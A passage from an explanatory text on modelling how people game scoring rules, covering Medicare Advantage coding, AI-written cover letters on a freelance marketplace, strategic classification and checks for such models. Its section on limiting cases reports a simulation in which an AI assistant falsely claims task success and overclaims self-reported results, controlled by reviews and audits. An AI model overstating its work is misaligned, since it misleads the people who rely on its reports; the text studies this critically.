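| Total | 76 |

Only the second row concerns diagnosis coding, so a modeller who treated the whole overpayment as a response to the coding incentive would overstate that response more than threefold. The overpayment in the first row arises because people whose spending the score overpredicts are more likely to join private plans.

The Congressional Budget Office has since published a similar total. It estimates that federal spending on a person rises by roughly 15% if she switches to a private plan, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). Its estimate draws on a review of existing research, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

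The coding figure also assumes that members of private plans are, on average, no sicker than people in traditional Medicare with similar demographic characteristics. MedPAC (2026) compares these two groups and attributes the remaining difference in scores to coding. If the private plan members were in fact sicker, the estimate for coding would be too high. Geruso and Layton's county averages don't depend on that assumption.

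Models often leave out harm to third parties. In Medicare, MedPAC estimates that the higher payments to private plans add about $175 a year to each beneficiary's premiums, including those of people in traditional Medicare, who get none of the plans' extra benefits.

The other input is how the designer reacts, and her past actions are a better guide to this than her powers. By law, the agency that runs Medicare has to cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9% to allow for their heavier coding of diagnoses. It may cut them by more but never has, although MedPAC estimates that scores in 2024 were about 14% too high. A model in which the designer corrects the rule as soon as the data justify it would describe this agency poorly.

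### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Medicare's insurers had years to adapt, but on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short jobs, a useful signal lost most of its value within months. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each application contained a price and a short letter. They had a language model grade each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the job.

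They compared applications from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the marketplace introduced its own tool, which writes a tailored letter with one click. Employers can't see who used it.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the marketplace's tool) |
| Increase in the chance of being hired from three more points | 30–40% | About 10% |
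| Price cut that helps as much as a one-standard-deviation better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Does a better letter predict a five-star result? | Yes | No detectable link |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored letter was evidence of the applicant's effort. Applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with five stars. This is close to the classic signalling model. Among applicants who wrote their letters with the marketplace's tool, those who spent longer had slightly *less* tailored letters. Time spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers can't observe that time and could no longer infer it from the letter.

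Only people who got the job have star ratings. As in the example of the employer with 400 applicants, this probably makes the letters look less informative than they were, so Galdin and Silbert treat their estimates for the period before ChatGPT as a lower limit.

To find out who gains and loses, they built a model of the market and estimated it on the earlier data. In the model, abler workers find it easier to put effort into a letter, and employers choose on price, reputation and the ability they infer from the letter. The researchers then simulated the market with letters that reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to need slightly higher pay, so they lost out when employers gave more weight to price. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker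 hires and left employers no worse off. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market.

These figures describe a simulated market in which letters have lost *all* their value, whereas letters in the real market had lost most of theirs by 2024. "Ability" is the model's estimate based on people's effort and prices, since nobody tested the workers. The simulated employers also can't adopt a new way of judging applicants, such as a short paid trial.

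Real employers did adapt. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same marketplace between January and September 2023. After the tool's launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell more among employers who had hired recently. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%.

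Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. Hiring could still have shifted from able to less able workers, as in the simulation, without changing the totals. But the result doesn't support the predicted fall in wages. They call it preliminary, and it covers only five months after the launch.

They also found that tailored letters lost value even when applicants hadn't used the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it, so people who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit. The move towards reputation may also hurt newcomers, who have none. A model of this market should count both groups among the third parties.

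### Putting a date on each estimate

A 2022 measurement of the cost of a tailored letter would have been badly out of date by the summer of 2023. The pass-mark example shows what a fall in cost can do. In that example, 40% of people are qualified, and a pass mark of 70 makes every decision correct when each added point costs 1. Suppose an AI tool halves that cost.

| Who has the tool | Errors if the mark stays at 70 | Lowest possible errors |
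|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0%, at 70 |
| Half the people at every level of quality | 5% | 5%, at any mark from 70 to 80 |
| Everyone | 10% | 0%, at 80 |
| Everyone, and points become free | 60% | 40%, by refusing everybody |

While the tool is spreading, people differ in how well they can game the score, and no cutoff works well. Once everybody has the tool, raising the cutoff is enough, as long as gaining a point still takes some effort. If it takes none, the score contains no information and the designer needs a different measure. The right response to the same fall in accuracy could therefore be to wait, raise the cutoff or change the measure, depending on how far the tool has spread and how much effort each point still takes.

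Gaming a rule can get easier without new technology, as people learn how to get around it. Between 2024 and 2026, Medicare phased in a new risk formula that gives less weight to diagnoses that private plans record unusually often. According to KFF, agency staff calculated that this formula would have left scores 1.5–2% too high in 2022, after the 5.9% cut. MedPAC estimates the excess under the same formula at about 4% in 2026. The methods differ, but KFF considers the two figures consistent because coding has tended to increase every year. Lucas's problem applies here too, since the 2022 data come from insurers responding to the old formula. MedPAC warns that coding may change further as insurers adapt to the new one.

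Insurers could respond to the next change in the same way. From 2027, Medicare will ignore diagnoses that insurers add by searching medical records, unless the insurers can link those diagnoses to a visit. The agency expects this to lower payments by 1.5%, but insurers could reduce the effect by linking more of the diagnoses to visits. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* treat the amount of lost payment that insurers recover as one factor in whether a change is worth its costs. A modeller has to assume a figure for this amount until the data arrive, and should try several.

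An estimate needs the date it was made as well as the year it describes. In 2025 MedPAC projected a 20% overpayment for that year, and in 2026 it projected 14% for 2026. The new formula explains part of the difference, but newer data had also shown risk scores growing more slowly. Someone who didn't know about the newer data would attribute too much of the drop to the formula.

The fieldwork for the Kenyan cost estimates ended in January 2020, when nobody could ask a chatbot to keep up a conversation by text. Since then, the cost of anything a person can produce by writing is the most likely to have fallen, while a long work history or ten years of repayments still takes time to build.

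A designer can watch for such changes without waiting for late outcomes. The average grade of letters on Freelancer.com was stable until the marketplace launched its tool, and then jumped. A monthly record of the average would have shown this at once. The jump alone wouldn't have shown whether applicants were putting in more effort or less, but it was a good reason to measure their effort again.

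## Testing the model before relying on it

A model with carefully measured inputs can still produce bad recommendations. The code may contain an error, the data may be too sparse to estimate a key number precisely, or people may respond in a way the equations don't allow. Five checks test for these problems. The easiest come first, because if the model fails them, the later results are meaningless.

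| Check | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Set rewards, costs or audits to an extreme | A formula that ignores incentives, or a coding error |
| Invent data with known parameters and try to recover them | Data that can't identify the parameters |
| Vary the assumptions and see whether the recommendation changes | Advice that depends on a number nobody has measured |
| Swap in another account of how people respond | Advice that depends on one idea of human behaviour |
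| Predict behaviour under a rule not used in estimation | A model that fits old data but can't predict a response |

### Limiting cases

A modeller knows the right answer in some extreme cases without any data. If passing is worth nothing, nobody in the model should game. In the small retraining model, where v is the variance of gaming ability, setting v to zero should make the best weight 1, because gaming then does no harm.

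Simulations can fail this check because modellers often use a logistic curve to turn reward minus cost into a probability of gaming, and that curve never reaches zero. With no reward and a cost of 1, the standard curve still gives each person a 27% chance of gaming.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) simulates a personal AI assistant that works through 3,000 tasks, chooses its effort and sometimes falsely claims success. Without checks, 33.3% of its claims are false whether or not it gets a bonus for every claim, because the formula for false claims depends only on how well someone can check the work. On tasks where the assistant reports its own results, it tries to overclaim 82% of the time without checks, even if it gains nothing.

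In the simulation, an unchecked bonus increases neither work nor claims, although Su concludes that it increases claims instead of work. An AI system might well overstate its results without a bonus, and a modeller who thinks so should enter that as a fixed error rate, separate from the response to the bonus. In the paper's other experiment, with two real language models and 60 short tasks, false claims stayed below 2% in every condition.

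### Recovering known parameters

Suppose the designer in the small model wants to estimate v from people's features. At a weight of β, the feature's variance is the variance of quality plus vβ². Before collecting any data, she can invent a population with a quality variance of 1 and v = 2, generate its features at β = 0.5, and run her estimation on them.

The features have a variance of 1.5, which fits the true values but also fits a quality variance of 1.25 with v = 1, or 0.75 with v = 3. If she doesn't know the variance of quality, she can't determine which is right from data from a single weight, however much she collects.

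Data from a second weight solve this in principle. With 200 people at each weight and normally distributed traits, comparing weights of 0.5 and 1 estimates v with a standard error of about 0.45. Comparing 0.5 and 0.6 gives a standard error of about 2.1, which is larger than v. A lender that plans to learn about gaming by varying its weights slightly should run this test first, because it may need far more borrowers or a larger change in weight.

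Recovering known parameters from simulated data shows that the method works if the equations are right. The test can't detect errors in the equations, because the same equations generated the data.

### Whether the recommendation changes

Modellers often vary an assumption and report how much the predicted error changes, but a designer needs to know whether she would have chosen differently. If quality has a part that no feature can reveal, for example, the predicted error rises by the same amount at every weight, so the best weight stays the same.

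Both change with v. The error is (1 − β)² + vβ⁴, and the table shows what happens when a designer is wrong about v.

| What the designer assumes | Weight she picks | Error if v is 2 | Error if v is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| v = 12 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 and 12 are equally likely | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

If she assumes v is 2 and it is actually 12, using the score does no better than ignoring it, and her error is 0.41 above the best possible. If she assumes 12 and it is actually 2, her error is 0.12 above the best possible. In this model, underestimating the spread in gaming ability does more harm than overestimating it, because the damage from gaming grows with the fourth power of the weight. The last row is easy to find because the error is linear in v. A designer who cares about her average error can therefore act as if v were 7, the average of her two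 guesses.

The range of values tested matters as much as the method. It is common to vary v by 50% around 2, which gives values from 1 to 3. Over that range, a weight of 0.5 is never more than 0.03 worse than the best weight, so the recommendation looks safe. The range should instead come from evidence about v, however wide that makes it.

Manipulation costs need the same treatment. A good template is the test by Hardt and colleagues, who built their rule with one cost function and simulated people responding according to another. Their rule held up well, but *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that this isn't guaranteed in general. Whenever two cost functions of the kind the paper studies weigh the features differently, there is a population for which a rule that is perfect under one does no better than guessing under the other.

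The pass-mark example shows how a small mistake can do this. The designer sets the mark at 70 because she expects people with a quality of 60, the lowest that counts as qualified, to be able to add ten points. If each point is 1% harder to add than she assumed, they can add only 9.9. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, this makes 0.1% of decisions wrong. But if half the applicants have a quality of exactly 60 and the rest have 59, every qualified person fails, and half of all decisions are wrong. A modeller should therefore check how many people are close to the qualifying level.

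Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the rule whose worst error across all plausible costs is smallest. In the small model, this approach gives a weight of 0.31, which protects the designer if v is 12 and leaves her 0.12 worse off if v is 2. It suits a designer who gets only one attempt, but a needlessly wide range of costs makes it too cautious. The range may also depend on the rule. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a designer whose first rule affects how costly manipulation will be later. In its simulations, a rule chosen with this effect in mind did better in the second stage than one chosen without it.

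### Signs and sizes

Some conclusions depend only on the sign of a parameter. In the small model, the best weight is lower than the one retraining leads to whenever v is positive. The advice to use 0.5 also depends on the size of v.

In Su's simulation, a full package of incentives, which assigns tasks to cheaper or more expensive models and adds graded permissions, reviews and audits, raises the value delivered per unit of resources by 135%, from 7.09 to 16.67. Su explains that two of the weights behind this result, both set at 0.30, are modelling choices, and that the qualitative conclusions depend on the signs of these weights while the percentages depend on their sizes. Readers should therefore not quote the 135% gain as a forecast.

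The claim about signs needs its own test, and the paper includes only part of one. The package stayed ahead throughout a sweep that varied five parameters by 50%, but the five didn't include the weight that turns effort into success. The other weight represents a built-in inclination to make an effort, and changing it to 0.20 or 0.45 moved the return by about 2% or less. But the three rival arrangements lack this inclination entirely. By the paper's formula, it alone would produce an effort of 0.30, more than half of the package's average of 0.556. The finding that the package sustains effort is therefore largely an assumption. The finding about returns depends less on this assumption, since most of the advantage comes from assigning tasks to suitable models.

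The designer's objective is also an assumption. When Su removed checking from the package, the return on resources rose by 14%, but the value left after paying bonuses fell by 8.7%. The checks are therefore worth keeping only if the bonuses cost real money.

### When the equations are wrong

More data reduces the error that comes from a small sample, but not *structural error*, which comes from using the wrong equations. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose that a forecast of θ makes the true chance of heads 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², while the model assumes 0.5 + kθ. With unlimited data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted k is 0.25, and the model recommends a forecast of 0.75. It correctly predicts that this forecast will have a squared error of 0.219. But it predicts an error of 0.250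 for a forecast of 1, when the true error is 0.200, so it misses the better forecast.

A wrong model of people's behaviour can still be better than no model. A method that assumes nothing about behaviour has no structural error, but it learns slowly. Under the guarantees that Lin and Zrnic compare, halving the error from limited data for a rule with nine weights takes about four times as much data with a model and about a thousand times as much without one.

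The part of a strategic classification model that most needs testing is the perfect best response. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) works out what it implies for a whole population. Everyone either moves exactly to the cut-off or stays put, so the scores should spike at the cut-off, as at the pass mark in the retraining example, and leave a gap just below it.

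Real scores often don't show this pattern. American credit scores from 2003 show no spike at 620, a common cut-off for the best loans, though lenders also used other information and other cut-offs. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. New York's school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks when teachers could raise scores that fell just short, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms. In Colombia, too, the bunching pointed to officials, who could record any score they liked. Perfect best response may describe people with that much control better than it describes ordinary applicants.

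The problem remains if costs differ between people, because that changes who moves but not where they move to. If the model lets people respond only approximately, the spike disappears but the gap remains, since nobody in such a model aims too low and fails.

Conclusions about retraining also depend heavily on the assumption that everyone games perfectly. In the pass-mark example, where everyone did, retraining settled at 65, with 5% of decisions wrong. Now suppose that one person in ten never games. At a mark of 65, the only people scoring from 60 to 65 are non-gamers, and all of them are qualified, so the designer lowers the mark to 60 to pass them. Unqualified people then game their scores up to 60, and the designer works her way back up to 65 before dropping the mark again. The error averages 7% over the cycle, which is worse than when everyone gamed. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that,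 for a single score with a cut-off, no stable rule exists if any share of people, however small, never games and the rest game perfectly.

They propose a *noisy response*, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Some people overshoot and others fall short, so the spike spreads out and the gap fills. There is then always a rule that no small change seems to improve, even if some people never game. The best mark also tends to be lower than it is without the noise. Perfect best response leads to the highest mark, and so the largest burden on qualified people, of any model in which nobody spends more than passing is worth and nobody is worse off when the mark falls.

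The designer now has to estimate the amount of noise. If the estimated noise variance is 10% too high, the paper guarantees only that, with one feature, the error will rise by no more than 32 percentage points. The actual increase may be far smaller, so it is worth calculating for the case at hand.

### Comparing rival responses

The next table takes three pass marks and gives the share of wrong decisions under five accounts of how people behave.

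| How people respond | Mark of 60 | Mark of 65 | Mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone games perfectly | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| One in ten never games | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Half think the mark is 3 points higher, half 3 points lower | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Everyone counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains | 4.4% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Nobody games | 0% | 5% | 10% |

A modeller who tried only the first two rows would recommend 70 with some confidence. Across all five rows, a mark of 65 never gets more than 5% of decisions wrong, while each of the others can get 10% wrong. The second row also shows that a model can be brittle on one question and not another, because a few people who never game the system keep retraining from settling but hardly change which mark is best.

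The rival accounts don't have to be exact to be useful. Lv and colleagues gave their simulated applicants three psychological biases, then trained some rules that anticipated only one or two of them. Leaving out one bias lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and anticipating only one lowered it by 3 to 5.4 points.

### Predicting a rule the model hasn't seen

Two models can fit all the data so far but give different predictions for the next rule. Suppose the designer in the small model has observed a feature variance of 1 with no reward and 1.5 at a weight of 0.5. If people's shifts grow in proportion to the weight, the variance in gaming ability, v, is 2, and the feature variance at a weight of 0.7 will be 1.98. If people ignore small rewards and their shifts grow with the square of the weight, a gaming-ability variance of 8 fits the same data, and the feature variance at 0.7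 will be 2.92. A trial at 0.7 would distinguish the two models. The best weight is 0.50 in the first and 0.47 in the second, so the trial is worth running only if someone is considering raising the weight.

A new rule used to test a model has to differ substantially from the rules used to build it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) discusses a benchmark for simulated economies that held out five families of test cases. Four of them repeated training families with new random numbers, and the fifth only scaled demand up or down, so a planner could pass all five and still fail as soon as the structure of the economy changed. The paper suggests that an independent team design some of the tests after the modellers have frozen their code, and that others come from real historical episodes. For a scoring rule, a test could add a new feature, replace a gradual reward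 with a cut-off, or make the stakes much higher.

The modeller should score the predictions separately for each rule. Suppose 20% of people game the system under one new rule and 40% under another, but the model predicts 40% and 20%. The model gets the overall rate of 30% right but would lead the designer to pick the worse rule. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) warns of this problem in its own results, in which language models imitated people playing economic games with 884 new sets of payoffs. The simulations can match how often people made each choice overall while wrongly predicting which payoffs led to which choices.

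A model can also predict well even when its parameters change between settings. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) fitted a model of how people judge probabilities to two versions of an experiment and used it to predict two others. The predicted medians look good, but a statistical test strongly rejects the hypothesis that people used the same decision rule across the versions. The estimated noise was 1.22 in the harder versions and 0.74 in the easier ones. A modeller who finds such a difference should be wary of applying the model to an even harder task.

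A model can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. The Kenyan model ranked the two kinds of disclosed rule correctly but overestimated the damage to the ordinary rule almost fivefold.

### What to disclose

A report of such a model should let a reader see which of these checks it passed and how far its advice extends. It should include:

- **The objective.** State whose goal the model serves, and whether it counts the applicants' costs and any payments to them.
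- **The source of each number.** Dave and colleagues label every structural assumption in their simulation as calibrated, anchored to outside evidence, or simply stipulated.
- **Limiting cases that fail.** If some gaming remains when the reward is zero, give the amount and the reason.
- **The range in which the advice holds.** In the small model, a weight of 0.5 beats ignoring the score as long as v is below 12. That tells a designer more than a predicted error of 0.375.
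- **Signs and sizes.** Say which conclusions would survive any plausible size of the assumed parameters, and name the parameters that nobody varied.
- **The responses tried.** Give the recommendation under each one, including those that contradict the main result.
- **Predictions made in advance.** Give the forecast and the outcome for each new rule, or say that no such test exists.
- **Tests left undone.** Su reports that the simulation never entered the conditions in which the paper's theorem about long-lived assistants would matter, and calls that test the most important one still to run.
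- **The code.** Other researchers found the mistake in the simulation of competing research labs by rebuilding the model.
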